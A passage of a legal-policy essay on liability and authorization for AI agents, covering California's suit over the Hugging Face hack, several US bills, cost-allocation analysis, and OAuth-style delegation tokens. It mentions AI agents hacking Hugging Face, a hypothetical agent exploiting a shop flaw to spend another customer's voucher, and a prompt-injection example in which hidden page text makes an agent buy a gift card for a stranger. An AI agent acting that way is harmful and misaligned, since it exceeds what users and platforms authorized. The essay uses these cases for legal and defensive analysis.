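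Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, which could make the total far larger.

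Boone reports that OpenAI said the state seemed to be picking on it for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. This is the tugboat owners' argument again, and it helps OpenAI only if the other laboratories were careful enough. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. These may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they don't excuse earlier carelessness. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information".

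Both lawsuits are at an early stage, and no ruling in either had been reported by early December 2026.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Congress could make these claims simpler by amending the CFAA. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. It is called the AI Agent Accountability Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its main provisions:

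- **Operators** would be liable for hacking damage or loss that they knew their AI agent would "recklessly" cause.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.
- **The US Attorney General and state attorneys general** could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the CFAA.

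The rule for operators, as summarised, mixes knowledge with recklessness. Software can't be reckless in the legal sense, so the word makes more sense applied to the operator. Roll Call reports that Hawley, announcing the plan the day before the hearing, spoke of making users liable for reckless deployment. Under either version, someone who sends an AI agent to buy coffee filters would face little risk of liability.

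The rule for developers is much stricter. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, while Hawley's announcement referred to reckless design. After the incidents of 2026, every developer of an advanced model should know that its agents may be able to hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A company that left a simulated exercise connected to the internet could be liable for failing to check. The CFAA currently bars civil suits over negligently designed software, and this rule would largely reverse that policy for AI agents. It would also impose criminal penalties for carelessness. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage, which is hard to justify if they only overlooked something.

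State enforcement would also be a considerable change, because only federal prosecutors can now bring criminal charges under the CFAA. Giving state attorneys general that power would help a state whose companies had been hacked while federal officials did nothing, but providers might face different standards for reasonable safeguards in different states.

### Objections at the Senate hearing

The main objection at the Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September was to regulation in general rather than to the bill's wording. Senator Rick Scott said that the United States has "got to continue to be competitive with AI", and Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. Liability costs companies money and time, and a Chinese laboratory may not face the same costs. But according to its summary, the bill calls for reasonable safeguards from developers, and a court deciding what is reasonable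 can take their cost into account. The objection is stronger against strict liability for developers, which Ohm recommended at the hearing.

Some Republicans would rely on voluntary promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said the country can't depend on voluntary commitments and has to make sure they aren't "empty declarations". Kim is surely right on this point, because if Hugging Face sued a company, it could not win on the grounds that the company had broken a moral promise.

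Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, raise a more technical difficulty. According to 葉, the hearing also discussed how users can strip the safety limits from such models. A developer might then be sued after a stranger removes reasonable safeguards from a model the developer no longer controls. A court could judge the safeguards as they stood at release, or it could treat the release itself as unreasonable if the developer knew how easily people could remove them. The second approach could make some open-weight releases too risky to attempt.

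Ohm also thought existing law could do more. State tort law could support claims for compensation, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair and deceptive practices. Johnson reports that some experts want regulators to treat an AI agent's hack as such a practice and fine the developer. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

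### Making the cheapest avoider pay

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss, and nobody spends more than necessary on precautions.

Suppose a provider's AI agent places a million orders a year at one shop. Three kinds of mistake occur, and each party could prevent them at a different cost. The numbers are invented.

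| What the AI agent does | Yearly loss | Users' cost to prevent it | Provider's cost | Shop's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders ten times the requested quantity | $200,000 | $100,000, by checking every order | $40,000, by having a second model check | $70,000, by querying odd orders |
| Exceeds a budget the user never mentioned | $60,000 | $10,000, by stating the budget | $50,000, by asking every time | $30,000, by allowing free returns |
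| Uses a flaw in the shop's site to spend another customer's voucher | $90,000 | Can't prevent it | $80,000, by monitoring each step | $15,000, by fixing the flaw |

Under Calabresi's principle, the provider would pay for wrong quantities, users for unstated budgets and the shop for misused vouchers. If nobody took precautions, the provider would bear $200,000 of the $350,000 loss, users $60,000 and the shop $90,000. Each party would save money by preventing its share, and prevention would cost $65,000 in total.

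A simpler rule that always held the same party liable would cost more. Under such a rule, the provider would spend $170,000 on precautions, or the shop would spend $115,000. If users were the liable party, they would spend $110,000 and still lose $90,000 through misused vouchers.

The division of liability depends on costs that a court would struggle to determine, because each company knows its own costs best and has an incentive to exaggerate them. If the provider's second model actually cost $75,000 to run, the shop would become the party that could prevent wrong quantities most cheaply.

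The principle also assumes that the party held liable can pay. A small provider with $30,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend $40,000 on a second model. Legally required insurance could help. Some precautions also depend on the user. If the second model flags an order of 40 packets and the user approves it without looking, making the provider pay for the whole loss would give users no reason to look.

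Amazon's claim that store owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue AI agents raises another problem, which is that a shop's precautions can also impose costs on its customers. Suppose the shop could block every AI agent for $5,000, by far the cheapest way to avoid all $350,000 in losses. If customers value the service at $1 per order, the block would cost them $1 million a year. A court that counted only the shop's cost of preventing harm would favour the block, even though it would cost customers more than it saved the shop.

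The principle works worst for break-ins. Hugging Face might have prevented the attack, for example by finding and cancelling the exposed logins, for much less than OpenAI would have had to spend to contain its agents. If so, the principle would make Hugging Face bear its own losses. Few people would accept this, just as few would excuse a burglar because the householder had a cheap lock. A shop, its customers and a provider can share losses partly through prices and contracts, but Hugging Face had no such arrangement with OpenAI and gained nothing from its test.

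## Tokens, agent identification and registries as ways to state permission

A court deciding what an AI agent had permission to do may have only a one-line instruction, some terms of service and a cease-and-desist letter as evidence. Users and platforms could provide better evidence by recording the permission before the agent acts, in a form that software can check. Websites have long done this for ordinary programs, usually with a standard called OAuth 2.0.

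### From a password to a token

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. If the calendar had the traveller's airline password, it could also cancel flights. With OAuth, the traveller logs in on the airline's own site and approves a narrower permission. The airline then gives the calendar a token, a string of characters that stands for that permission. The calendar never sees the password, and it can keep checking for changes while the traveller is offline.

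An AI agent can get access in the same way, for example when a customer asks it to reorder coffee filters from a shop that accepts tokens.

1. The agent's provider sends the customer to a page on the shop's site that lists what the agent is asking to do. This list is the scope.
2. The customer logs in and approves the scope. The agent may read past orders and spend up to $50, and the permission lasts one hour.
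3. The shop issues a token linked to the customer, the provider, the scope and the expiry time.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends.
5. The shop checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that its scope covers the request.
6. If the customer or the shop revokes the token, the shop refuses any later request that carries it.

The customer approves at 2 pm. At 2.10 the agent looks up last month's order and buys the same filters for $18. At 2.20 it tries to buy a $45 coffee grinder, but the shop refuses because that would bring the total to $63.

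The shop has to keep a running total for this to work. If it only compared each purchase with the $50 limit, both purchases would go through. Basic OAuth scopes are just labels, such as "read orders", so a spending limit also needs an extension that lets the token carry amounts and other details.

Under this arrangement, the customer has approved the access and the shop has issued the token to the provider, which settles the question that divided Facebook and Power Ventures. The provider of a cloud AI agent benefits most, since a court may well treat it as the one accessing the shop. The shop can also prove revocation more easily than with a letter, because it has a record of when it began refusing requests. But if only the software received the refusals, they don't show that anyone at the provider knew of them.

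A limit that the shop records but doesn't enforce is harder to classify. If the shop's server had let the grinder through, the $50 limit would have looked more like a written policy than a gate. The Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether such policies can limit authorized access.

### Credentials signed by the user

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the company whose software presents it. It doesn't show whether that software is an AI agent, or which one. South and colleagues propose adding this information with three linked tokens:

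- **A user ID token** identifies the user. It comes from an identity provider, a company such as Google whose logins other websites already accept.
- **An agent ID token** identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token** refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it cryptographically, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

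The agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can only read text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

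In the coffee filter example, the shop issued the token, so it was evidence of the shop's permission. A delegation token comes from the user and is evidence only of the user's permission. A shop that has never dealt with the provider could use a delegation token to confirm that a real customer had sent the agent, but could still refuse the agent access.

The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's task. This would reduce a problem with Wu's presumption, which makes authorization depend on an instruction the platform never sees. If the summary read "reorder coffee filters" and the agent opened ten years of order history, the shop would have reason to ask why. But the customer would have to tell the shop more about what they wanted.

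South and colleagues also see benefits for contract disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by something a legal agent had no permission to do, if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. A shop that can check a token has less need to rely on appearances. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also gives people some protection when the other side skips an agreed security procedure that would have caught an error. If the shop had agreed to check spending limits but accepted an order for 40 packets that exceeded them, the customer would have a better chance of getting out of the purchase.

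Most people won't write a scope in computer code. South and colleagues suggest that a user could describe it in plain language, for example by typing that the agent may use the files for one project but not the financial folders. An AI model would turn this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, the user would check the list, and conventional software would enforce it. The researchers don't think the plain-language version is safe on its own, because a phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous and planted text can trick a model into ignoring the user's limits.

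The user's check is probably the weakest step. A long list of folders is tedious to read, and a mistake in it is easy to miss. Software could instead ask for approval before each risky action, but people who see too many requests start approving them without looking.

### Mandates for shopping and payment

Some companies have built similar records into online payments. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a "mandate". A customer who is present signs the finished cart, with its items and price, while one who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The standard that OpenAI and Stripe published for selling through AI agents uses a payment token that works only with one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

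A signed cart is strong evidence if the customer later denies ordering 40 packets. Conditions signed in advance are weaker evidence, because someone may still have to decide whether a particular purchase was what the customer meant. Neither kind of mandate helps much if a shop refuses AI agents. A shop that adopts one of these protocols has already agreed to sell through agents, so it is unlikely to complain that their access is unauthorized.

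### Whether AI agents should have to identify themselves

An AI agent can identify itself without presenting a token. The simplest way is to put its name in the user-agent string, which Perplexity declined to do for Comet. South and colleagues consider the string insufficient for security, and any program can copy another's. A cryptographic signature, like the one OpenAI's cloud browser adds, is much harder to fake. The provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature proves whose software sent the request, but not which user asked for it or what that user approved.

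*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should be free to send AI agents wherever they could go themselves, and that agents should identify themselves in return. Without identification, a platform that wanted to admit its customers' agents couldn't distinguish them from malicious bots with valid logins. Platforms also told the researchers that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. A platform that can recognise agents can limit how fast they send requests instead of blocking them.

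Compulsory identification reduces privacy. People can read most public web pages without giving their names, but they would lose that anonymity when using an AI agent that had to name them. Pattison and colleagues would therefore let an agent show that somebody had authorized it without revealing who. This seems a reasonable compromise for public pages. The issue is smaller in a logged-in account, where the shop already knows who the customer is and learns only that software is acting for them.

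Identity providers also create a privacy risk. If Google confirmed an AI agent's credentials at every site, it could learn that the agent had visited a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer and a job board. South and colleagues mention two remedies, both of which make the system more complicated. The identity provider could give each site a different pseudonym for the same user, or the agent could carry a signed credential and show each site only the parts that site needs.

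The competition objection is harder to answer, because a label that helps a shop admit AI agents also helps it block them. A platform could use the label to slow down a rival's agent while its own worked normally, and customers might conclude that the rival's product was bad. Pattison and colleagues would forbid this by requiring platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means that works. Platforms could restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or keep a support group for humans only, but not to protect their own competitive position. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that protecting advertising income would be a good enough reason, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

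A law that required AI agents to identify themselves but let platforms refuse them for any reason would mainly strengthen the platforms' power to block them. A small provider would then have good reason to prefer an agent that looks like an ordinary browser.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require AI agents to prove their authorization and large platforms to give them access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The firm says the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

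The draft applies to consumer services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. That would include the largest shops and social networks, as well as any AI service of that size. A company that sends AI agents to other platforms might therefore have to let competitors' agents onto its own.

Users of these platforms could choose an AI agent to manage their purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents and give competitors' agents access equivalent to what its own agent gets. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes another aim as preventing "double agents", assistants that appear to serve the user but work for the platform.

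The provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms, and then the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate them. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. The draft counts people who run an AI agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an open-source agent would have to register before using the platforms' interfaces. That seems excessive for someone making their own purchases.

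Senator Mark Warner's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, explains that an AI agent would have to make clear to websites that it has valid authorization. Under the draft, the FTC would write rules for verifying requests and for promptly telling platforms when a user withdraws permission. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Privacy would depend partly on how much of that identity each platform sees.

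The draft also gives AI agents duties that resemble those of a human legal agent. An agent must not benefit at the user's expense or act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations", which is close to the test for implied authority. It must keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It may use the user's data only for the service the user asked for, so selling the data would be illegal even if the user had clicked "I agree". Software can't be held responsible for a breach, so the draft requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure their agents comply. A pattern of violations would count against the provider, but a single mistaken order might not.

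A platform could refuse an AI agent if its provider hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also set privacy and security standards and turn away agents that failed them. It would have to explain any refusal to the provider and the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. The platform could charge heavy users a fee, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving them access, and lost advertising income doesn't fit easily into any of those three.

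This is close to the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu recommend, and it would largely replace the platform veto for the biggest American sites. The draft doesn't amend the CFAA, and it preserves every other "privacy or security provision of Federal law", which may include the CFAA. But a platform could hardly call an agent's access unauthorized if federal law required the platform to allow it.

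But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address AI agents that control a user's own browser and visit the site as the user. It is written for agents that use a separate entrance. The bill wouldn't protect an agent like Comet unless it used that entrance, and the existing disputes about blocks and terms of service would continue. The firm also says the bill doesn't specify when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract, or who pays when an agent with valid credentials books a much more expensive hotel than the user expected.

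### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about organisations that have AI agents in their networks and may not know it. An employee can start one, or a supplier can include one in other software. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 9 September 2026 (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

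A bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to write standards for AI agents. The standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, cutting off their access and keeping tamper-proof logs of what they do. Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to comply. Axios cautioned that other AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session.

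An inventory could help a company notice an intruder's AI agent, because nobody would have registered it and any unlisted agent would be suspicious. The logs could be more useful to courts. OpenAI's investigators had to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from an enormous volume of records, and a company trying to hide wrongdoing could delete or edit its own. Reliable logs would show what the agents did and when, but proving what the staff knew would take other evidence.

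Voluntary standards could also affect negligence cases. A company that had ignored published federal advice on monitoring its AI agents would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. Still, a court would not have to treat the standards as the measure of reasonable care, just as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* did not defer to what most tugboat owners did.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it, including Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and Infoblox, which specialises in the internet's domain name system. Infoblox's chief legal officer praised the bill for building on that system. These interests are a reason to check whether the standards favour particular products, though the standards may still be a good idea.

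### Misusing a valid token

A token is useful only if the platform issues or accepts it. OAuth doesn't require a platform to do either, so one that dislikes AI agents can decline. Tokens therefore can't settle whether a platform may refuse every agent. Congress could settle that with a law like Warner's, and the courts may settle parts of it case by case. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet, a provider whose agent works in the user's own browser may see little reason to ask for a token that the platform could later revoke.

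Scopes are also much less specific than the instructions people give. A scope of "spend up to $50" doesn't restrict the AI agent to coffee filters, so it would allow a $31 carton of eggs. The shop could offer narrower scopes, such as one for a single product, but the agent would then need a new approval if that brand were out of stock. Agency law's test of what a reasonable helper would have understood remains useful for working out what the user meant within the scope, although a $50 limit reduces the possible loss from a wrong guess.

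An AI agent can also do harm with a valid token. Suppose a product page contains hidden text telling agents to buy a $30 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The agent has already spent $18 on the filters, so the gift card brings the total to $48, which is within the token's spending limit, and every check succeeds. The token does limit the loss, because the thief gets $30 instead of everything the customer's card allows. But the shop has no sign that anything is wrong unless it also looks for unusual purchases.

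An attacker can also steal a token, and many tokens work for whoever holds them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with login credentials that people had carelessly left online. Theft is less dangerous if the token expires quickly or is tied to a secret key that the thief doesn't have.

A thief who uses a stolen token has no permission from anyone, so the access is unauthorized, just as it would be with a stolen password. But a provider that uses a valid token to read the customer's orders and then sells the data to an advertiser has stayed within the access the shop granted. Under *Van Buren*, the customer would probably have to rely on contract or privacy law instead of the CFAA.
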